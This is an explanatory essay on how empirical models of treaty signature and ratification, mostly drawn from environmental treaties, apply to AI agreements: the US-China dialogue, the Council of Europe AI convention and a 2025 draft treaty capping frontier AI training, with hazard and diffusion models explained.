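# What empirical models of treaty accession predict for AI safety agreements

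## How states join treaties, and three kinds of AI agreement

A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. For most modern multilateral treaties, an official depositary, often the Secretary-General of the United Nations, keeps a public list of which states have signed or ratified and when. Political scientists and economists have used these lists to estimate which kinds of state join, how long they take, and whether one state's decision influences others. Most of their evidence comes from environmental treaties, and much of the rest from human rights and arms control treaties.

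Governments have begun to make agreements about artificial intelligence, and some researchers want them to go much further and halt development of the most capable systems. Can we predict from past ratifications which states would join an AI safety agreement, and when?

How relevant ratification records are to an AI agreement depends a good deal on the kind of agreement. They are much more relevant to a treaty that puts inspectors inside data centres than to two lines in a summit fact sheet, though both can be called AI agreements. It also depends on what counts as joining, because under treaty law a state usually joins in stages, which can be years apart.

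### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first agree on a text, often at a conference or in a body such as the UN General Assembly, and the text then opens for signature. Signature is a government's formal approval of the text, and it usually does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty. But a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that sets the general rules for other treaties.

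Ratification is the act by which a signatory becomes bound by a treaty. Some states "accept" or "approve" a treaty instead, which has the same legal effect, and researchers generally count all three as ratification. The executive usually has to send the treaty to the national legislature first, so a treaty that ministers and diplomats favour can still wait for years or fail. A state that never signed can become bound in a single step, called accession.

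Even then, the treaty may not bind the state straight away. A treaty's main duties bind nobody until it enters into force, and many treaties have a minimum participation rule, which delays entry into force until a set number or type of states has ratified. A state that ratifies after the treaty has entered into force is usually bound within a few weeks or months.

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism went through all of these steps. The General Assembly adopted it in 1999, but only 42 states had signed it when terrorists attacked New York in September 2001. Within three months, 131 had signed. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, trace the jump to the diplomats at UN headquarters, who reached a strong consensus after the attacks and urged their governments to sign. Governments were less eager to ratify, and the process dragged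 on in a significant number of the signatory states. The convention needed 22 ratifications and entered into force in April 2002. At the end of 2001, about two thirds of the world's states had signed it, but it did not yet bind any of them.

### Why researchers count ratifications

Gaps of this kind are the main reason most of the literature deals with ratification. International lawyers give signature little weight because it imposes few duties, and many political scientists have followed them in regarding it as symbolic. Governments sometimes sign for reasons that have little to do with carrying out a treaty. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change partly to signal to constituencies at home that it represented their interests, and it signed the statute of the International Criminal Court to keep a say in the court's development. The United States has ratified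 neither. Ratification is also more practical to study because a list of ratifications and accessions covers every party to a treaty. A list of signatures leaves out the states that acceded, and some treaties, such as those of the World Trade Organization, offer accession only.

Elsig and Milewicz think this neglect goes too far. In their view, a signature puts pressure on the body that has to ratify, because a legislature that refuses must explain itself to voters and treaty partners, and the country's reputation may suffer. They also point out that the countries keenest to sign are mostly not the ones keenest to ratify. Established Western democracies lead the ranking for signature, new democracies in Eastern Europe lead the ranking for ratification, and only Denmark, Norway and Spain rank high in both. If signing and ratifying were two steps in one decision, the rankings should look more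 alike.

Their explanation for signature starts with the diplomats who negotiate the treaty. A diplomat who has drafted part of a text has a personal stake in it, and one who has traded concessions with colleagues feels some obligation to stand by the bargain. Both ties should lead diplomats to press their governments to sign. The examples come from the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of genetically modified organisms. The deputy head of Brazil's delegation recalled being happy with one article because it repeated, almost word for word, instructions from the capital that the delegation had hesitated to put forward. These diplomats play little part in ratification, which is mainly in the hands of parties, interest groups and legislators. Taking part in negotiations should therefore speed up signature but have little or no effect on ratification.

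To test this, Elsig and Milewicz began with 76 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 2005. All were open to every state, dealt with global concerns and were new rather than adjustments to older treaties. They removed treaties that states can join only by accession, and those on private international law, which specialists draft without the usual diplomats. That left 52, on subjects from human rights to trade. They followed 193 states up to 2008 and modelled how long each state took to sign and to ratify each treaty.

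They measured participation in two ways. The crude measure, available for all 52 treaties, was the size of a state's mission to the UN in New York. The better one was the size of its delegation at the negotiations, which they could find for 13 prominent treaties (those whose full titles had at least 200,000 Google hits). The prominent treaties are a harder test, since political leaders presumably control their diplomats more closely when voters are watching.

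| Comparison | By size of UN mission, 52 treaties | By size of negotiating delegation, 13 treaties |
|---|---|---|
| One more representative | 0.8 to 1.9% more likely to sign | 1.5 to 5.3% more likely to sign |
| Large (90th percentile) against small (10th percentile) | 1.14 to 1.37 times as likely | 1.05 to 1.17 times as likely |
| Largest against none at all | 2.65 to 10.75 times as likely | 2.21 to 14.71 times as likely |
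| Effect on ratification | None | Significant in one model, gone in the others |

The last row matters most for forecasting membership. It shows a clear effect on signature but no reliable effect on ratification, even though the states, treaties and control variables are the same.

The size of the effect on signature is harder to determine. The ranges in the table come from models with different control variables, and the high figures come from those that leave out how democratic and how rich a state is. Controlling for both lowers the effect of one more person at the UN mission from 1.9% to 0.8%. The figures of ten or fourteen times compare the biggest team with no team at all, but the difference between ordinary large and small teams is modest.

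It is also unclear whether larger delegations cause states to sign early. A government that already likes a treaty may send more people to negotiate it, and would then sign early however its diplomats came to feel about it. Elsig and Milewicz report that delegation size correlates only weakly with national power (0.21), so their result is unlikely to reflect only the habits of great powers. But a small state that cares a great deal about one subject could still send a large delegation and sign early for that reason.

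Their explanation of why ratification differs from signature also has limited support. They attribute the difference to domestic politics, which fits the wider literature, but the index of domestic political constraints they tried had no significant effect on either act. The difference itself seems well supported, but the reason for it still seems open.

Subject matter also made a difference. States were 37 to 56% more likely to sign a security treaty than a human rights treaty, but only 18 to 19% more likely to ratify one. "Security" in this study includes crime and diplomatic relations, so the figures may not hold for arms control alone. Still, they suggest that an AI agreement presented by governments as a matter of national security might collect signatures quickly, as the terrorism convention did, without that speed being a good guide to when those states would be bound.

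### Political commitments: the US-China dialogue

Governments can also agree about AI without making a treaty. A political commitment is a public undertaking that is not legally binding, such as a declaration that dozens of states endorse or an understanding between two leaders. No legislature has to approve it, it has no date of entry into force, and a government can let it lapse without formally withdrawing.

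The most consequential current case involves the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for contacting each other about serious AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that some had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz added that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

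The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), gave the same two items one sentence each. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency kept writing "artificial intelligence". This small difference suggests how loosely such an understanding ties the two sides to a common text.

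Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more positive about its uses. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

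Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, talking for an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips. Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

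The one new result concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use it. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes two versions of the pledge from that interview. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions"; in the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. A week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In AsiaOne's account of the interview, Bessent mentioned no result from the dialogue that the two governments had promised for November.

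A researcher who studies ratification has little data here, because there is no text open for signature and no date on which either country became bound. The researcher can observe only whether the meetings take place and whether anybody uses the channel.

### Framework conventions: the Council of Europe's AI treaty

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to national law or to later agreements, called protocols. States join one through the usual process of signature and ratification. One already exists for AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024 to its members and to non-members that had helped negotiate it.

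The convention requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and maintain a procedure for assessing and reducing risks. They can largely choose how to do this. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on systems not yet in use. The convention would therefore mostly not apply to a laboratory that trains a dangerous model without releasing it.

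The convention is also lenient towards companies. Its principles apply directly to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other private activity, Article 3 requires a party only to address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, and lets it choose how. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the full set of principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures". The European Union will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, which it passed before the convention opened for signature, so joining required little that it was not already doing.

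On 15 May 2026, the EU became the first to ratify the convention, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). It was still the only one on 23 October 2026, when the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Some web pages wrongly report that it has been in force since early 2026, when nobody had ratified it.

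Ten of the 21 signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU itself. Montenegro followed that November. Seven more signed in 2025, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026, and Albania's signature on 15 June is the latest on the list. China is not on the list. The EU's 27 member states are not listed separately, so the number of signatories understates how many countries the convention would cover.

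The pattern resembles what Elsig and Milewicz found, in that governments that took part in the negotiations signed promptly, but very little happened afterwards. This is only weak evidence, since two years is not long for a treaty to spend in national legislatures. But the United States already looks like an example of the gap between signing and ratifying. The Biden administration signed the treaty, and the current administration, whose officials speak against global governance of AI, would have to take the next step towards ratification.

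### Frontier AI limits: the 2025 draft agreement

A frontier AI limit is a binding agreement that caps or halts the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists, and no governments are known to be negotiating one, but there is a detailed draft. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until somebody knows how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

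The draft's central rule caps the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The cap is low even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about four times the limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap deliberately, because nobody knows at what scale danger begins and because better algorithms keep increasing how capable a model can be for a given amount of computation.

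A cap does little if states can secretly break it, and the draft is designed for members that do not trust one another, so they would verify compliance by tracking chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised processors from a very concentrated supply chain, which gives inspectors something physical to count. Member states would first locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services, then track new ones from the factory onwards. Any cluster larger than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

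A rough calculation shows how the limit on clusters supports the cap on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored group could therefore do small-scale work but could break the main prohibition only very slowly, unless it hid several clusters and managed to combine them.

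Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access until engineers had developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence through better algorithms or make cheating harder to detect. This ban seems much harder to verify, since ideas can't be tracked through a supply chain, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Against states that stay outside, it provides for export controls on chips, sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt their AI projects.

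Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and everyone would go without some of the benefits of better AI. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. But it would restrain the activity that worries them most, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly does not restrict.

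The agreement is meant to include every country, but the United States and China would found it. They would form an Executive Council and could later admit others to it who have real leverage over AI development. Few parties would have a say in changing the agreement, so that it stays flexible. A third country would therefore join a treaty whose terms the founders might later change without its consent.

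The plan needs both founders, the United States and China, and before long it needs nearly every other state. By the draft's estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. A joint halt that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues make a bold prediction about accession, which is that once both founders are in, almost all other states will follow. They expect that some would come to understand the risks, others would want security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions could persuade the rest.

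## How researchers estimate a state's chance of ratifying

The prediction that almost every state would follow the United States and China into a frontier AI limit is a claim about probability, and ratification records can at least show how often states join treaties and how long they take. The simplest method, which many early researchers used, is to pick a date and compare the states that had ratified by then with those that had not. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, shows how the choice of date can mislead. One team chose a date three years after the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Another chose a date five years after a European protocol on sulphur emissions. In both cases most of the eventual ratifications came later, so the teams counted many future members as states that stayed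 out.

Most researchers now use survival analysis, a method from medicine that often measures how long patients live. For treaties, it measures how long a state goes without ratifying.

### Hazards

Each row of the dataset covers one state, one treaty and one year, and contains a 1 if the state ratified the treaty that year and a 0 if it didn't. Norway signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and has not ratified it, so its rows for 2024 and 2025 would both contain a 0. Once a state ratifies a treaty, it leaves the dataset for that treaty, since it can no longer ratify it. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) uses a dataset of this kind, covering 220 environmental treaties and about 160 countries between 1950 and 2000. States that gained independence after a treaty opened enter at independence,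 and the few states that withdraw from a treaty re-enter the dataset. It has 538,036 rows, of which fewer than 1% contain a 1.

The hazard is the probability that a state ratifies in a particular year, given that it has not ratified before. If a treaty is open to 100 states and two ratify in the first year, the hazard that year is 0.02. Only 98 states can still ratify in the second year, so two more ratifications would mean a slightly higher hazard.

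When a dataset ends, many states have still not ratified, and nobody knows whether or when they will. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, because the missing part of the record lies to the right on a timeline. Survival analysis uses what is known about them, for instance that a state went twelve years without ratifying, and makes no assumption about the thirteenth. This works as long as the cut-off date is unrelated to the states' decisions. In October 2026, every signatory of the AI convention except the European Union was right-censored. Counting them as refusals after two years would repeat the mistake of the early studies.

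Most studies that pool many treaties use one dataset, which political scientists at ETH Zurich published in 2010. It covers 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties that opened between 1950 and 2000. The list includes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention that bans biological weapons, so "environmental" is a loose label. The average hazard is about 0.018 in the year a treaty opens and 0.023 in each of the next two years. It falls to about 0.01 by the fourth year after opening, stays near that level until the fifteenth, and is close to zero afterwards.

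Such small numbers are easier to judge over a longer period. The chance that a state ratifies within n years is one minus the chance that it fails to ratify in every one of them:

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

With a constant annual hazard of 0.02, a state's chance of ratifying within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. This is slightly less than ten times 2% because a state can ratify only once. The hazards in the ETH data decline over time, so the chance is lower, about 14% after ten years and 19% after sixteen. The table applies those hazards to 180 countries and compares the result with the average number of ratifications in the same dataset.

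| Year | Hazard | Chance of having ratified by the end of the year | Expected number of 180 countries | Average number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 0.018 | 1.8% | 3 | 3 |
| 1 year later | 0.023 | 4.1% | 7 | 8 |
| 2 years later | 0.023 | 6.3% | 11 | 12 |
| 3 years later | 0.02 | 8.1% | 15 | 15 |
| 4 years later | 0.01 | 9.1% | 16 | 17 |

Because both columns come from the same records, the match checks the arithmetic but does not test the model. By the end of 2000 the average treaty had 30 ratifications, so more than half came in the first five years. Ratification also seems to have become harder over time. With other factors held constant, the odds that a state ratified in a given year were about 23% lower after the 1992 Rio conference on the environment than before it.

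Bellelli and colleagues think the hazard falls as a treaty ages because the agreement "cools down", and they advise its supporters to win over big states early. Durham University (2023), summarising the same team's later research, likewise reports that ratification is most likely in the first three years and quickly becomes less likely after five. But the average hazard can fall even when no state has lost interest. Suppose that half of 100 states have a hazard of 0.2 and the other half will never ratify. The average hazard starts at 0.1. After five years, most of the keen states have ratified and left the dataset, so the average among the rest is about 0.05, although each remaining state is as likely to ratify as it was at the start. The decline is therefore a good guide to when states ratify, but weaker evidence that a late campaign must fail.

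The ETH data also show how many treaties each country had ratified. By the end of 2000, France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties, Spain 127 and the United Kingdom 126. Russia had ratified 82, the United States 74, Brazil 58, China 50 and India 49. The average country had ratified 35. The United States and China, the two countries that a limit on frontier AI needs most, had ratified 29% and 20% of the treaties, far less than the large Western European states but more than most countries. These shares probably understate how willing the two countries are to ratify, because some of the treaties cover regional matters such as Baltic salmon or European bats.

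### From averages to particular states

An average hazard is a poor forecast for any one state. To connect it with the characteristics of states and treaties, researchers mostly use a discrete-time logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes recorded year by year:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³

h is the hazard for one state and one treaty in one year. The x's are characteristics, such as the state's income or whether the treaty sets numerical targets, and t is the number of years the treaty has been open. The three terms in t let the hazard rise or fall along a curve over time. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps h between 0 and 1 whatever the value of the right-hand side. A computer finds the coefficients a, b and c that make the recorded 0s and 1s most likely.

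Raising x by one multiplies the odds by e^b. Spilker and Koubi estimated a coefficient of −0.27 for "hard" treaties, a category explained below. Since e^−0.27 is 0.76, a hard treaty has 24% lower odds of ratification in any year than a soft one. Odds and probabilities are almost the same when the hazard is small, so a hazard of 0.02 would fall to about 0.015, and the chance of ratifying within ten years would fall from 18% to 14%.

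The next table converts their main coefficients in the same way. Each row holds everything else constant.

| Characteristic | Change in the yearly odds of ratifying |
|---|---|
| Constitution requires a legislative supermajority (compared with no legislative vote) | 32% lower |
| Constitution requires a simple majority (same comparison) | No clear effect |
| Full democracy instead of full autocracy | About 50% higher |
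| Income per person twice as high | 9% higher |
| Economy twice as large | 9% higher |
| Treaty offers assistance to all members | 35% higher |
| Treaty offers assistance to developing countries | 73% higher |
| Treaty is "hard" | 24% lower |
| Treaty concerns a global public good | 42% lower |

A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. The lower odds in the last row are what one would expect if states prefer to let others pay.

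### Democracy, income and veto players

Democracy is the most familiar predictor of ratification. The usual explanation is that citizens who can vote, organise and publish can press a reluctant government to join. Bellelli and colleagues report in their survey that every later study that controlled for democracy found a positive relationship with ratification. The size of the effect is less certain. In the ETH data, it stops being statistically significant when researchers model the passage of time more flexibly.

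Richer states also ratify more. High-income countries have ratified 57% of the environmental treaties open to them, developing countries 43%, and the least developed countries 36%. Some researchers explain this by saying that people want a cleaner environment once they have met more urgent needs. That explanation might not carry over to AI. A simpler one is that poor states have fewer officials and less money to carry out a treaty, which fits the results for assistance. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, a separate study of 211 treaties, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found that provisions for assistance had their largest effect on the poorest tenth and the poorest quarter of countries.

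The evidence on veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a state needs before it can ratify, is more mixed. Spilker and Koubi expected that requiring any vote in the legislature would make ratification less likely, because it adds people who can block it. They found no such effect for simple majorities, perhaps because the government already controls a majority in most parliamentary systems. Requiring a supermajority did make ratification less likely, and not only because of the United States, where two thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty. They applied information on constitutions from 2007 back to 1950, but the results held when they left out the countries most likely to have rewritten their constitutions.

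Other findings on domestic institutions are mixed. According to the Durham survey, Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) found that states with more veto players were less likely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. But Elsig and Milewicz tried an index of political constraints and found that it had no effect on ratification. *Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation*, a study of treaties deposited with the UN, finds Latin American states no less likely to ratify what they have signed than states in North America and Europe, and suggests that domestic institutions would probably not explain a regional gap if there were one. A specific rule that lets a minority block a treaty seems to predict ratification better than a general measure of how divided power is.

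Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, studied 350 treaties on subjects including disarmament and human rights, one of the few large samples from outside environmental policy. Left-wing leaders ratified faster than right-wing ones, but only in democracies, and the gap became negligible after the Cold War. This evidence suggests that forecasts for an AI treaty today should not rely mainly on who is in office. An individual leader can still block ratification, as Jair Bolsonaro did in Brazil with the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

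States with more environmental pressure groups are more likely to ratify environmental treaties, but researchers have found no significant effect of industrial lobbying. Bellelli (2019), in *The determinants of environmental policy and diplomacy*, argues that this is because companies let a government ratify a treaty and then lobby over how it is implemented, where they have more money at stake. His tests on domestic policies support this explanation.

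### Do deeper treaties attract fewer states?

Many scholars of international relations assume that negotiators must choose between a shallow treaty with many members and a deep one with few. A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Researchers cannot observe depth directly for hundreds of treaties, so they read the texts and record whether each one has certain features.

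Bernauer and colleagues (2013) recorded several features of 211 treaties separately and modelled how many ratifications each treaty had received by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical obligations had 30% fewer ratifications than others. Monitoring and enforcement provisions, which the researchers had expected to deter states, had no significant effect, and the estimates were slightly positive. Dispute settlement clauses were associated with 29% more ratifications, general assistance with 79% more, and assistance to developing countries with 648% more. The researchers concluded that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more members.

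The last figure is probably too high. Negotiators tend to include aid for developing countries when they want every country to join, so these treaties would probably have attracted many members anyway. The authors admit that they could not fully correct for the effect of expected membership on a treaty's text. Still, the effect of assistance has the same direction in both studies, and it is one of the largest in Spilker and Koubi's results.

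Three years later, Spilker and Koubi, who had both worked on the 2013 study, published results that look less hopeful. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had lower odds of ratification, as the table above shows, and the result was the same when they required only one feature or all three. This doesn't support their conclusion that any one of the features is enough to deter states, because a combined measure can't separate the effects of its parts. The 2013 results suggest that numerical targets account for most of the deterrent effect, while dispute settlement makes ratification more likely.

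The coding also depends on fine judgements. The 2013 study records the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change as having monitoring but no enforcement. The 2016 study treats monitoring and enforcement as one item and gives the convention a 0. A score of 1 would have classified the convention, the best-known example of a soft treaty, as hard. The convention regulating whaling sets numerical limits but counts as soft because it has no other feature on the list.

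Even the finding on numerical targets is contested. Bellelli and colleagues cite a study of 55 agreements that found more ratifications for those with precise targets, perhaps because the targets made the commitment more credible. Researchers can also infer little about depth from a target unless they know where a state started. The European Union could easily have accepted precise obligations in the AI convention if they had matched its own AI Act.

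The most important finding for a frontier AI limit is that monitoring and enforcement do not make states less likely to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with it. First, monitoring in most environmental treaties may be so weak that states can ignore it when deciding whether to ratify. The study counts the Kyoto Protocol as having enforcement partly because of a committee, the Subsidiary Body for Implementation. Second, negotiators may leave strict monitoring out of a treaty when they expect it to drive states away, and governments that foresee a hard bargain may never start negotiating. The treaties in the sample would then be those with monitoring that states could tolerate.

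The authors reply that if negotiators only wrote what everyone could accept, treaties would have similar numbers of members, but the numbers in their data range from 1 to 180. They also got similar results for rich and poor states, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. This shows that negotiators don't anticipate every objection, though they may still anticipate some. The authors think they probably underestimated how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states. The finding is good reason to doubt that the mere mention of monitoring deters states, but it is almost no evidence of how they would respond to inspectors with permanent access to a strategic industry.

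States seem more likely to ratify a treaty if its text lets campaign groups, business associations and other non-state bodies attend the members' meetings, a provision that is easy to include. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer found this pattern in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, which covers 178 treaties and 154 countries between 1950 and 2011. They suggest that such groups bring expertise and help governments win support at home.

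### States that could never have joined

A more basic problem with most of these estimates is that they count states as failing to ratify treaties that, in practice, aren't open to them. The ETH dataset pairs every sovereign state with all 255 of its treaties, on the grounds that each is legally open to all countries. Only 113 of them have no obvious regional focus, and the rest include agreements on seals in the Wadden Sea and on the protection of the Alps. The dataset gives Brazil a 0 for each of these every year, the same value it would get if it had considered joining and declined.

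Suppose a treaty concerns only the ten states that border a sea, and five of them ratify it in the first year. The true hazard that year is 0.5. If a researcher pairs the treaty with 180 states, the hazard appears to be 5 in 180, or about 0.03. The 170 states the treaty doesn't concern stay in the dataset until it ends and are recorded every year as not ratifying, which also makes the hazard seem to fall more over time than it does. Estimated probabilities of ratification are therefore too low whenever a sample pairs regional treaties with states outside the region.

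Bellelli built the first dataset that identifies each treaty's potential members. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, then used such data to estimate hazards only among states that could have joined. The full dataset covers 263 agreements and 198 countries from 1950 to 2017. Their model also gives each country and each treaty its own baseline, to account for unmeasured reasons why some countries join more readily and some treaties attract more members. Most earlier large studies accounted for neither kind of difference, which the researchers think casts some doubt on those studies' estimates.

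With the correction, regional agreements were two and a half times as likely to be ratified as global ones. The older approach would tend to hide this difference because it fills the records of regional treaties with states that had no reason to join.

The bias seems to have little effect on whether each predictor raises or lowers the chance of ratification, since the ETH researchers' main results barely changed when they dropped the regional treaties and kept the other 113. The estimated ratification rates are less reliable. The average country in their data had ratified 14% of the treaties by 2000, while in the corrected data even the least developed countries have ratified 36% of those open to them. The corrected data run seventeen years longer and include different treaties, so the bias does not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. The ten-year figure of 14% calculated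 earlier is therefore best read as a lower bound for a treaty that a state has some real reason to consider.

Researchers need to take the same care with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which did not open to every state. If they divided its ratifications by the number of states in the world, the resulting rate would depend on which states were eligible to join as well as which wanted to.

### Where AI agreements fall on the scale

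Political commitments are among the shallowest agreements. A US president can make one quickly, even without the support of two thirds of the Senate that a treaty would need. Because political commitments aren't ratified, they have no ratification hazard for the models to estimate.

Like the UN climate convention, the AI convention has no numerical targets, which should make ratification more likely. So should the fact that its signatories are mostly rich democracies. For the United States, the supermajority rule lowers the chance. Comparing the climate convention with the Kyoto Protocol, which has emission targets, gives a rough idea of how much the lack of targets helps. By 2006, 170 countries had ratified the climate convention and 109 had ratified the protocol, although the convention had been open for five years longer.

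A frontier AI limit like the one in the 2025 draft counts as hard because it has a numerical cap on training and elaborate monitoring and enforcement. But the scale has only two values, and the UN convention on desertification is in the same class. A cap that stops a country's leading companies from building their next product is far more restrictive than that convention. The 24% reduction in the odds therefore indicates the direction of the effect but is very likely too small. Safety from dangerous AI would also be a global public good, which lowers the odds further. Assistance raises the odds, and a founder could offer poorer states access to computing power or existing models in return for joining. This would do little to attract the United States and China, which already have both.

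The domestic predictors are mixed for the United States and China. Both have very large economies, which raises the estimate. Wealth and democracy also raise it for the United States, while autocracy lowers it for China. Industrial lobbying has no measured effect on ratification, but that finding may not carry over to a ban on large training runs. Companies may usually save their effort for the implementation stage because a treaty leaves them something to win there. A ban would leave AI companies much less to win at that stage, so they would have more reason to fight ratification itself.

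The supermajority rule probably matters most. In Spilker and Koubi's results, a state that needs only a simple majority is more than twice as likely to ratify a soft treaty in any year as a state that needs a supermajority is to ratify a hard one. If the soft treaty has an 18% chance of ratification over ten years, the hard treaty has about an 8% chance. A frontier AI limit before the US Senate would be a hard treaty that needs a supermajority.

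## Whether one state's ratification leads others to ratify

The estimates so far don't account for how one state's decision affects another's. For example, the 8% estimate for a frontier AI limit before the US Senate is the same whether or not China has joined. That estimate would be too low if China's ratification convinced senators that the limit could work, and too high if it convinced them that the United States could benefit from the extra safety without giving up its own projects.

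Political scientists use the term diffusion when one state's ratification changes the probability that another ratifies. They usually distinguish four channels. A government may learn from early members what a treaty costs to carry out. It may join to compete with them, for instance because its rivals for foreign investment have joined. A stronger state may pressure it by threatening to withdraw aid or military protection. Or the government may imitate countries it regards as peers, to avoid looking like a laggard.

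These channels don't always favour ratification. If a treaty raises costs for industry, a rival's decision to join also gives a country a commercial reason to stay out. *International regime formation revisited* (Perrin and Bernauer, 2010) describes a foreign ratification as a signal about implementation costs, competitiveness and the damage to a country's reputation if it refuses to ratify. One government could take that signal as a reason to join, and another could take it as a reason to stay out.

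### Spatial lags

Researchers can rarely observe influence directly, so they test whether a state becomes more likely to ratify after states with close ties to it have done so. The usual tool is a spatial lag, which is a weighted count of other states' past ratifications:

sᵢ = wᵢ₁y₁ + wᵢ₂y₂ + … + wᵢₙyₙ

Here yⱼ is 1 if state j had ratified the treaty by the end of the previous year and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how close the tie is between states i and j. A state's weight on itself is 0, and researchers usually scale its other weights to sum to 1. The lag then runs from 0, when none of the state's partners has ratified, to 1, when all of them have.

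The lag depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose a country does half its trade with one large neighbour and a tenth with each of five small ones. If only the large neighbour has ratified, the lag is 0.5 when neighbours are weighted by trade and 0.17 when they are weighted equally. If only the five small ones have ratified, the trade-weighted lag is still 0.5, but the equally weighted lag is 0.83.

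The lag enters the regression as one more characteristic of the state:

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + ρsᵢ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A positive ρ means that a state is more likely to ratify when its partners have ratified, and a negative ρ means that it is less likely to. If ρ is 0.5, a state whose partners have all ratified has 65% higher odds of ratifying than one whose partners have all stayed out.

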